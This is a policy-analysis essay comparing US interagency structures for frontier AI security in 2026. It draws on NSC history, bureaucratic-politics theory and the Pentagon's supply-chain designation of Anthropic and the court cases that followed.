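# Which interagency structures produce coherent frontier AI security policy

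## How Washington divides up frontier AI security

Frontier AI security policy is what a government does about the security risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, this includes testing the models, controlling exports of the chips that train and run them, helping the companies that build them prevent theft, defending computer networks, responding to incidents, and deciding how the military and intelligence agencies may use the technology. No single agency is in charge of all this work. Congress passed the relevant laws at different times, mostly to address other problems, and gave the powers to different officials.

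Even if each of those officials does a good job, the country can end up with a policy whose parts conflict. One department may promote sales of a chip abroad while another wants to keep it at home. The practical question is which way of organising the departments best produces coherence, meaning that a policy's goals and tools agree, that this agreement lasts, and that the agencies carry the policy out. The candidates are control from the White House, leadership by one department, a committee that works to fixed rules, and a new agency. Comparing them requires some knowledge of who is responsible for what now and what the law allows each of them to do.

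### Who held which task in late 2026

President Trump assigned many of the tasks in two directives of June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) deals with the military and intelligence agencies. Neither directive mentions export controls. They appear in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an office-by-office guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal jobs. In October Trump added a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. One of its leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

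| Task | Main holders | What they can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; National Security Agency (NSA) | CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements; the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Horizon; Federal Register |
| Controlling chip exports | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce | Write rules and grant or refuse licences | Horizon |
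| Protecting labs from theft | NSA's AI Security Center, with the Departments of War and Energy and the director of national intelligence | Offer willing companies threat intelligence, mock attacks and help with vetting staff | White House |
| Defending networks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security, for civilian agencies; the Department of War and the Committee on National Security Systems for military and classified networks; Treasury for software flaws that affect industry | Issue binding orders to federal agencies; work with companies that volunteer | Federal Register |
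| Responding to incidents | Michael, for the Super Intelligence Force; the FBI | Collect reports from labs; investigate intrusions | Stan; Horizon |
| Military and intelligence use | The secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and the director of national intelligence | Set rules of use, buy models, cancel contracts | White House |

Responsibility for network defence is split among so many bodies because the law divides computer systems by owner. Under a 2014 federal information security statute, the secretary of war is responsible for military systems, the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies' systems, and CISA for most of the civilian government's. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body for the most sensitive networks, originated separately in a 1990 presidential directive (House Republican Policy Committee,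 2026).

Most of what the government can do to a frontier lab depends on the lab's consent. Companies choose whether to let CAISI or the NSA see a model before release, and Trump stated in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Export law is the notable exception. Horizon reports that in June 2026 Commerce, with support from BIS, used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. So one of the few compulsory powers over a model belongs to a department that Trump left out of the NSPM-11 memorandum, which he addressed to fifteen officials but not to the secretary of commerce.

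Agencies' responsibilities also change quickly. Treasury had almost no part in AI policy until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks that same day. By June, his department was leading a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and co-leading, with the NSA and CISA, a classified test of models' cyber abilities. CISA took on its share of that work under its third acting director, after losing about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon expects another reshuffle if the next alarming advance comes in biology, since different offices handle biological threats. That seems right, and it means that any fixed list of responsibilities will become outdated.

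### Who can direct and who can sign

Congress gives most powers to the heads of agencies, by title. White House staff can tell an agency what the president wants, and can argue, cajole and threaten to escalate the matter, but they usually cannot sign a rule or grant a licence.

In *Main Street Legal Services, Inc. v. National Security Council* (2016), a non-profit law firm at the City University of New York had asked the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, for the minutes of its 2011 meetings and for records on drone strikes. Only an "agency" has to answer such requests, so the Second Circuit considered whether the NSC does more than advise and assist the president, and above all whether it has authority of its own. The court found that the NSC has none. Without a presidential directive, a majority of the council cannot make any member act within the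 department they run. Once the president approves a policy, the department heads carry it out with their own powers, at the president's direction.

That case was about access to records, and it does not settle how far a president may dictate a decision that Congress assigned to a secretary. An office within the Executive Office of the President can also have real power. The Second Circuit noted that courts have treated the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, as an agency, and that Congress gave the US trade representative authority to enforce trade agreements. Congress could give an AI office similar authority.

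A general statute also lets presidents delegate their own powers in writing to a department head or another Senate-confirmed official, which excludes the national security adviser. This limit is not entirely clear-cut, because the U.S. Code's *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024) preserves any inherent right to delegate. Authority over export licences and similar matters, though, starts with the official whom Congress chose.

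The June directives work within this limit. Trump told the secretary of homeland security to issue compulsory orders on network defence through CISA, after consulting the budget director, the national security adviser and the national cyber director. NSPM-11 follows the same pattern. The secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director write a joint strategy on AI risk, and four White House officials review it before publication. If an AI supplier repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, the agency head ends the contract. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Both directives end with the standard clause preserving the legal authority of each department and its head.

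The staff still have influence because they have the president's ear, and a president can dismiss a secretary who refuses to sign. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2009) describes the NSC staff as a major factor in forming national security policy and, at times, in carrying it out. The June order is a good example of influence without signing authority. According to press accounts collected by Horizon, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office of a few dozen people, led much of the drafting. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pushed for the voluntary approach, and David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, got an earlier version delayed. But a policy that needs a binding rule still needs an agency willing to issue it. Coordination also depends on someone above the agencies insisting on being consulted, because an agency with the power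 to act can otherwise do so before telling the others.

### The committee ladder

Departments and White House offices reach joint positions through the many meetings, papers and rules that officials call the interagency process. Its best-known form is a hierarchy of committees under the National Security Council (NSC).

Suppose two departments disagree about how much access an ally should have to a restricted model. The dispute begins in a working group that handles one region or subject. Its members, usually at about the rank of assistant secretary, draft the options. If they cannot settle it, the dispute goes to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet under the deputy national security adviser. It then goes, if still unresolved, to the Principals Committee, which consists of the cabinet secretaries without the president. If they cannot resolve it either,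 the president hears the National Security Council's advice and decides. The departments carry out the decision while the lower committees monitor progress.

*History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997* (State Department, Office of the Historian, 1997) recounts how this arrangement took four decades to develop. In the National Security Act of 1947, Congress created a council of seven, chaired by the president, to advise on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. The act provided for a small staff under an executive secretary but did not mention a national security adviser. Harry Truman disliked having Congress choose his advisers. He attended only 10 of the 55 meetings that followed the first, and council members learned to press their views on him in private. He returned to the meetings only because of the Korean War.

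Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to staff work, built the first real hierarchy of committees for the National Security Council. His assistant Robert Cutler called it the "policy hill". Departments drafted papers at the bottom, a Planning Board of assistant secretaries reworked them on Tuesdays and Fridays, and the council took them up on Thursdays. Decisions then went down the other side to an Operations Coordinating Board, which ran more than 40 working groups to follow up on them. Eisenhower chaired 329 of the council's 366 meetings. John F. Kennedy, who preferred ad hoc groups, dismantled the system.

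The committees returned under Ronald Reagan, in excessive numbers. His administration began with three senior interdepartmental groups, then added 22 more and 55 lower-level groups, some of which met only once. Amid the confusion, NSC staff members, including Oliver North, ran their own operations. This ended in the Iran-Contra affair, in which the staff arranged arms sales to Iran and money from the sales went to rebels in Nicaragua. Brent Scowcroft, who sat on the board that investigated the affair, became George H. W. Bush's national security adviser in 1989. The new administration replaced the groups with one Principals Committee, one Deputies Committee and eight Policy Coordinating Committees. The list in FAS's *National Security Directives (NSD)* says Bush signed the directive creating them on 30 January, but the State Department's historians say he signed it on inauguration day. Bill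 Clinton kept the top two levels and renamed the lowest.

The historians judge that the NSC worked effectively under Scowcroft, through the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Gulf War. They give as much weight to Bush's own experience and to the easy relations between Scowcroft and Secretary of State James Baker as to the committee structure. It is hard to say how much the structure contributed, because no one can test how the same committees would have worked with people who got along less well.

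Who chairs an interagency group matters a good deal. On Reagan's inauguration day, his incoming secretary of state, Alexander Haig, gave the White House a draft directive that would have put the State Department in control of the interagency groups. Haig had served under Nixon and believed that whoever ran those groups controlled the options that reached the president. Reagan's senior aides evidently agreed. They feared that the draft took too much power from the president, and Haig never got a reply.

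Presidents can also bypass the NSC's committee process, since no statute requires them to use it. In the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), Trump gave the usual reason for having this process, which is that threats often involve more than one department. Yet the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June 2026 order, according to the reports in Horizon. In the order, Trump gave the council no task and mentioned the national security adviser once, as someone to consult.

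### Four structures

American governments have drawn on four basic designs for work that crosses departments.

In a White House-centred structure, presidential staff set the goals, frame the options and direct the departments. The current example in AI is the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

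A lead agency has main responsibility for an issue, and other agencies advise it. Lyndon Johnson tried this in 1966, when he made the secretary of state responsible for supervising and coordinating the work of all departments overseas. The Office of the Historian calls the results mixed. Kennedy had already run into the basic problem that State lacked enough authority over departments of equal rank.

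A rule-bound committee decides by fixed procedures, with deadlines and a set path of appeal. In export licensing, for example, Commerce sends applications to other departments, which must answer within a set time and can appeal a decision they dislike to a higher panel. The NSC's hierarchy of committees is formally similar, but a president can skip levels at will, and a dispute can stay at one level for months.

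The remaining option is to create a separate agency with a single mission and its own head, staff and budget. The United States had one for arms control, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), from 1961 to 1999.

Real arrangements mix these designs. The Super Intelligence Force answers to the White House, but its four leaders all have other jobs: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and an undersecretary of war. Treasury leads the vulnerability clearinghouse but must consult ONCD, the NSA and CISA when setting it up. Mixing can work if no two officials believe they have the same job. In January 1982 Reagan signed a directive that made the national security adviser responsible for developing and coordinating national security policy, and gave the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, "overall direction,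 coordination and supervision" of interdepartmental work on foreign policy. By June the two sides were fighting over how to respond to Israel's invasion of Lebanon, and Haig resigned.

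## What makes a policy coherent, and how to tell

Comparing these four designs requires a way to judge the policy they produce. Cejudo and Michel (2015), in *Addressing fragmented government action*, treat coordination and coherence as related but different. Roughly, coordination is something officials do, and coherence is a quality of the resulting policy. Counting meetings is not enough to judge coherence, because agencies can meet every week and still issue rules that work against each other.

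Scholars have had trouble defining coherence. May, Sapotichne and Workman (2006) compared 18 policy areas in *Policy Coherence and Policy Domains* and noted that their colleagues generally want more coherence but have developed little theory of it and done little to study it in practice.

### Four tests

A coherent policy has stated goals that officials can pursue together and tools, such as rules, licences, purchases and penalties, that do not cancel each other out. Its decisions hold long enough for agencies and companies to act on them, and the agencies carry the policy out.

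*The challenge of policy coordination* (Peters, 2018) gives examples of governments failing to coordinate. An environmental agency may try to reduce intensive farming while the agriculture ministry tries to raise production. Their goals clash, and their policy tools probably will too. In another example, the agencies' goals did not conflict, but they failed to coordinate in carrying out a decision. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security announced that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico without telling the State Department, which issues passports and suddenly had to produce millions of them.

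Peters borrows a definition of coordination from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Under this definition, decisions are coordinated if officials have adjusted them so that the harm any one does to the others is, to some degree, avoided, reduced, counterbalanced or outweighed. Because harm can be outweighed, an export control that reduces American chipmakers' sales can belong to a coherent policy of supporting the industry, provided that officials noticed the loss and judged it worth accepting.

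Coherence also doesn't require a single master plan. Peters reproduces a nine-step scale that Les Metcalfe developed to study the European Union. At the bottom, ministers decide alone. Further up, they inform and consult each other, then avoid open divergence, then seek agreement, then submit to arbitration. A government-wide strategy is at the top, and Peters thinks very few groups of organisations get near it. A government in the middle of the scale could probably pass all four tests, as long as someone settles the important disputes.

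### What coherence leaves out

A policy can be coherent and still be wrong. If a government's leaders believed frontier models could do no serious harm, they might abolish model testing, lift chip controls and tell every department to buy freely, and the resulting policy would pass all four tests of coherence. If the belief were false, coherence would make matters worse, because no agency would have hedged against the error. Peters makes a related point about redundancy, noting that security agencies may deliberately keep several intelligence sources and sets of sensors to catch threats that one source misses and to expose false alarms.

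Coherence is also separate from strictness. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, criticised the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity as too weak. A leaked draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before its release to other trusted partners. The final order allows 30, and participation is still voluntary. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had earlier floated the idea of licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Either approach could be coherent. A voluntary scheme needs the rest of the government to avoid discouraging companies from taking part, and a licensing scheme needs an office with enough staff to review the applications.

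Disagreement among officials doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is incoherent. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for influence over AI policy. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news". Even if the report is right, officials who argue before a decision may improve it. Arguments do harm when they leave companies without a decision, and Curi also reported that the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models but had not published it.

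Speed is also weak evidence of coherence. In February 2026 the government made a major decision about a frontier AI company in one afternoon, and it was still defending that decision in court in November.

### The Anthropic designation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. The contract terms for the Pentagon ruled out using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in force, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

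That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits, on the ground that the company was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

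At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating the contract, made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter a model mid-operation, that it wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also objected that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and thought surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It said it could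 not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic then announced its next model, Mythos, on 7 April, and other federal agencies "scrambled" to get it, according to CSIS. The California court cites news reports from about that time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing protocols for agencies to use Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked with senior White House officials about working together. CSIS also lists Anthropic among the companies that had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

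Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The procurement law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no articulable basis for expecting Anthropic to do so. She also held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a hearing.

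On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that motive is irrelevant. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

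The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of her narrower statute, so both rulings can stand on that point. But they conflict on the facts behind the free-speech claim. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term. The rulings also conflict on whether the Pentagon could act before hearing from the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the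 case.

The Pentagon's stated goal of using what it buys for any lawful purpose is compatible with another agency's wish to find software flaws with Mythos. Trump's order conflicts with that wish, because a government cannot stop all use of a company's technology and also adopt its newest model. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

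The tools conflicted more plainly. One of Hegseth's threats implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to keep using, while the other implied that it was too valuable to lose. Both make sense as bargaining, but the government could hardly have defended both as policy. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products out of all the department's systems within 180 days, yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Mythos well within that period. The NSA may not have broken the deadline, but the deployment ran counter to the order's purpose.

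The decisions also did not hold. Lin blocked the president's order and the first designation on 26 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation on 8 April. Trade associations told Lin that contractors faced a "compliance crisis" without clear guidance. Judges caused some of this instability, and no White House structure controls them. But the Pentagon had made its decision easier to challenge. Its regulations require the undersecretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote it instead. The statute also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth's letters to the committees did not discuss any.

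Obedience was the only test that the February order passed easily, at least at first. The General Services Administration and the federal personnel office cut off Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP", "per POTUS". Lin counted eight civilian agencies that issued termination orders, most of them within hours. NASA also ended at least some access, then reportedly adopted Mythos in April, after Lin's injunction left it free to. So prompt compliance alone is poor evidence of coherence.

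### One company, several agencies

Different agencies may properly treat one company differently, so perhaps none of this matters much. Their different jobs are a large part of why they want different things, and Peters counts specialisation as a real value that too much coordination can damage. A commander needs to know that a model will work in combat. A testing office needs access to every powerful model, arguably most of all to those from suppliers the government distrusts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case without suggesting sabotage, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates uncertainty about whether that system will be available when needed.

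This reply would fully justify the Pentagon in buying from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. Anthropic's lawyer conceded the same point at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The reply does not justify an order to every agency, because such an order rules out the differences between agencies that the reply defends. It also justifies the label less well, because if Anthropic might corrupt a model it supplies to the Pentagon, then the NSA and NASA have the same reason to worry.

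The government could have restricted the company's models by use, barring Claude from weapons and allowing Mythos for network defence, but someone would have had to write that distinction down and defend it. The Pentagon said it didn't do this because examining every use by every prime contractor would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that reason. It is a fair reason for a broad rule inside one department, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the government would treat the company as a partner.

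### Structure or president?

Trump announced the ban himself, before Hegseth announced the designation, so the episode does not show that Washington lacked an office able to reconcile the Pentagon with everyone else. A committee might have warned him, but it could not have overruled him. A president with firm views can produce results like these under almost any structure, though critics later blame the structure.

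Presidents also choose structures that suit them, as Eisenhower did when he built his committees and Kennedy did when he scrapped them. If steady policy tends to accompany orderly committees, that may be because steady presidents prefer such committees. There have been too few presidents to test this statistically. Fourteen people have held the office since Congress created the NSC in 1947, and only two of them, Joe Biden and Trump, have had to make policy for frontier AI.

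The records are also incomplete. CrossGov's handbook *assessing the level of policy coherence* recommends studying policy documents, legal acts and case law, and then interviewing experts. Interviews are needed because a policy can look better in documents than it is. Hegseth's determination stated, as the law requires, that no milder measures were reasonably available, and only the lawsuit showed how little evidence supported that statement. Most interagency disputes never reach a court, and the NSC does not have to release its minutes.

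Some comparisons can still help separate the effect of a structure from the effect of the president. One is between presidents who used the same structure. The separate arms control agency lasted from Kennedy to Clinton, so its successes and failures under eight presidents give some evidence of how much depended on who was in office. Another is between subjects that one president handled through different structures. Structures that Congress fixed in law are especially useful because the sitting president did not choose them. So are routine decisions such as export licences, because there are too many for a president's personal views to settle each one.

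Comparisons between countries offer more cases. Lægreid, Nordø and Rykkja (2017) examined how top civil servants in European central governments rated the quality of coordination, and whether their ratings varied by country and by the mechanisms in use. The findings apply only loosely to Washington, because they are based on perceptions and because European cabinets share power in ways that American ones do not.

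The most informative way to study a single case is to trace, at each step, who had to be consulted, whether an objection reached the person deciding, and whether it changed the options. In the Anthropic case, this shows that a regulation required an assessment from an official who was not running the negotiation, and that Hegseth decided without one. No one knows whether the assessment would have changed his mind, and Lin declined to presume that it would not have.

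## Why agencies pursue different goals

In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept its terms, while other agencies wanted the best available tool for finding software flaws. They all answered to the same president. The best-known theory of why parts of one government want different things comes from research on a nuclear crisis.

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered a group of officials and outside advisers, known as the ExCom, which considered six responses, from doing nothing to invading the island. He chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, explained these events in three ways in a 1969 article and in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), which he revised with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999.

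### Three explanations of one blockade

Allison's rational actor model treats a government as if it were one person choosing the best means to an end. On this account, Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba because it showed resolve, gave the Soviet leaders time to back down and kept an air strike in reserve. To explain a policy, an analyst looks for the goal that makes it sensible. Allison thought most writers on foreign policy reasoned this way, largely without realising it.

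For frontier AI, the model predicts that the United States will choose tools that suit its aims. A government that wants to stay ahead of China will restrict chips, protect its labs from theft, and test AI models more closely as they become more dangerous. This prediction fits the general direction of events, since Trump ordered classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities within about two months of the Mythos announcement. But it doesn't explain why a government would ban a company's products and then adopt that company's newest AI model. An analyst could explain this by assuming a hidden goal, such as driving a harder bargain, but with enough hidden goals the model would fit almost any behavior.

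In the organisational process model, large organisations divide up tasks and follow standard procedures, and leaders can choose only among the options those procedures can deliver. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, retells Allison's main example, the Cuban missile crisis. The Air Force had a plan for bombing Cuba as part of an invasion but none for destroying only the missiles, so its officers talked of some 500 sorties when only about 40 missile sites were known. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a limited strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

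This model predicts that agencies will handle AI with the tools they already have, which fits what Commerce and the Pentagon did. Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to an AI model, and the Pentagon used its supply-chain label in a dispute over contract terms. The model's prediction that agencies will change slowly fits less well, because Treasury went from a marginal role in AI policy to a leading one in about two months. Krasner raised the same difficulty in 1972, just after Richard Nixon visited China, because routines can't explain a sudden change of course.

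Bureaucratic politics is the theory that government decisions result from bargaining among officials whose policy positions reflect their offices. The result may be a decision none of them would have chosen alone. In the Cuban missile crisis, a strong coalition of advisers formed behind the blockade before anyone cleared up the confusion over the Air Force's numbers. Allison argued that Kennedy's own fear of looking weak to Congress, voters and his officials ruled out a purely diplomatic response.

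The theory of bureaucratic politics predicts that AI policy will consist of compromises and will shift when the people involved change, even if the danger stays the same. The June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity looks like such a compromise, with 30 days of early access instead of the leaked draft's 90, but it would look the same if Trump had simply preferred 30 days. Evidence for the theory often has this weakness, because outsiders see the result and have to guess at the bargaining.

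### What officials defend

Morton Halperin, who had worked on defence policy under Lyndon Johnson, did much to explain where officials' goals come from. He wrote the paper *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972) with Allison, and then the book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974).

The best-known claim in this literature is that officials' policy positions depend on the jobs they hold ("where you stand depends on where you sit"). A job largely determines whom an official meets, what information they see and which failures they will have to answer for. The treasury secretary has to explain to Congress why a cyberattack stopped the banks from working, while an undersecretary of war has to explain why a weapon is late. The positions officials take can be sincere. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, quotes Allison's observation that career officials come to believe that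 the health of their organisation is vital to the national interest.

Halperin also argued that the people who run an agency share an idea of its core mission and defend that mission and its budget above other things. They value autonomy too, meaning the freedom to work without anyone else's permission. An agency should therefore welcome new tasks that resemble its core mission, neglect those that don't, and resist giving outsiders a veto. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic fits this well. Emil Michael objected to the company's wanting a say in operational decisions, and an official guarding the Pentagon's autonomy would probably have made the same complaint about any supplier.

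Allison called the regular procedures through which a government makes and carries out decisions "action channels". They determine who takes part, at what stage and with what power. Alexander Haig tried to control them with his draft directive of 1981. In AI policy, a dispute over a contract goes through the Pentagon official negotiating it, while a question about foreign access to a model goes through Commerce's licensing staff. The Pentagon official can therefore see a lab as an unreliable supplier while the licensing staff see the same lab as a national asset.

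### Who picks the players

Krasner thought this approach was misleading because the president chooses most of the important players, can dismiss them, and decides who gets to speak to him. Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose job as attorney general gave him no claim to a part in the missile crisis. Presidents also influence budgets, move tasks between agencies and create new ones. He also thought the approach was dangerous because it gave leaders an excuse. Some of its supporters had described the Vietnam War as a failure of the machinery of government, which voters can't punish as they can elected leaders.

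Krasner also disputed Allison's history. Ten days passed between the decision to fly over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, and Allison blamed a struggle between the CIA and the Air Force over control of the flights. Krasner replied that engine failure and bad weather accounted for five of those days. He argued that the longer hesitation before the decision reflected Kennedy's own reluctance to lose a plane while defending a policy of restraint.

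Krasner's own article contains some of the best evidence against him. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade line from 800 miles to 500, and Allison's evidence suggests that the ships did not move promptly. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface without the president's knowledge. This happened while Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time. Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing about how agencies carry out decisions than about how presidents make them.

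Krasner also conceded, more importantly for AI, that when a president isn't paying attention, agencies may start policies that suit their own needs and may work at cross purposes. He blamed leaders for failing to assert control. He may be right, but that is little help in choosing a structure, because no president can follow every export licence and model test. When the president isn't involved, agencies act according to their own goals and procedures.

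Later work supports parts of both views. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that presidents have the most power over setting the agenda and choosing among options. Bureaucratic politics best explained how mid-level career officials behaved and drew up those options. One war is a narrow basis for a general rule, but if the pattern holds, an interagency structure will affect policy mostly before the president sees it, through the people who write the options paper.

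### How much office predicts

Robert Art, another early critic, doubted in 1973 that office predicts what senior officials will want. Plenty of historical evidence supports him. During the Cuban missile crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara was much less eager to use force than the officers under him. In debates on Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, Krasner notes, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives.

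Allison explained such cases by saying that officials bring "baggage" to their jobs, such as their values and experience, and that this affects how they respond to the pressures of office. Krasner replied that if baggage decides the important cases, the theory loses much of its power to predict. Krasner was right about cabinet secretaries, but Art did not go as far as rejecting the theory.

Art, quoted by Rhodes, held that lower-level officials do predictably take the positions that serve their institution's long-term interests. They are likely to get their way on "bread and butter" issues such as budgets when neither the president nor the relevant members of Congress care much about the outcome. Otherwise, their success depends on how strong their allies in Congress are, how hard their own chiefs will fight and how determined the president is. This version of the theory is much easier to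 defend, but it is hard to check for AI because the views of career staff who test models or process licences seldom reach the press.

Another criticism concerns the models' logic. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found it hard to tell what each model assumed and thought that many of Allison's predictions did not follow from his assumptions. They sorted possible models by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, whether they are fully rational and whether they have complete information. Allison's accounts of routines and of bargaining could both fall into the same category, in which many imperfectly rational people pursue conflicting goals. Allison and Halperin had already merged the two accounts, which Bendor and Hammond thought was probably a step in the wrong direction. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign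 Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that some of the conceptual problems remained in the 1999 edition.

Halperin's mechanisms may still be real despite this criticism, because a loosely stated theory can identify real causes. But the criticism does show the need to separate failures to coordinate from conflicts over goals. Officials who share a goal can still fail to coordinate, as Homeland Security and the State Department did over passports, and an early phone call may be enough to prevent this. If officials want different things, more communication will only make the disagreement clearer, and someone has to decide between them.

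Rhodes tested the theory statistically on the US Navy's choice of ships and aircraft, a case that should favor it. The Navy has rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface officers, and insiders have often described the choice as a contest among them. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, has great influence over the result. One civilian secretary of the Navy compared himself to a truck driver whose steering wheel isn't connected to anything. If office and background shape decisions, the Navy should have bought more aircraft under chiefs who had been pilots.

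Rhodes calculated the share of the Navy's procurement budget that went to aircraft in each fiscal year from 1956 to 1988. He then tested whether having an aviator or a submariner as chief of naval operations affected that share, controlling for wartime and a long-run trend. Only the trend, a gradual decline in the aircraft share, was statistically significant. Even Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who said he had corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation, had no clear effect on the share, which averaged 34.5 per cent under him and 35.5 per cent under the three chiefs before him.

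The theory was supposed to let an observer predict results from who held power, and in this case it didn't. Rhodes found that ideas about what the Navy was for explained its purchases better. A modest effect could easily go undetected in thirty-three annual budgets, however, and the stable shares could reflect a truce between the communities, which would itself be a kind of bargain. The test also covers only rivalry inside one service, so it is weaker evidence about disputes between departments, where officials have different legal duties as well as different backgrounds.

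### The factions of 2026

By autumn 2026, reporters were describing two camps within the Trump administration. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews managed within Commerce, which had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the other camp, David Sacks and Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow model development or reduce competition among AI companies.

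These accounts rely partly on unnamed sources, who may have reasons to exaggerate a rift. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, but also said that people had different views. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to work out possible guardrails, so any rift was not due to a lack of contact.

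Michael's position is the easiest to predict from his office, because the Pentagon wants the most capable models quickly and on its own terms, and a rule that delays a release also delays the military's access. But Michael is a former Uber executive, and a career in technology companies might have led him to the same view, so it's unclear from his position whether his office or his background matters more.

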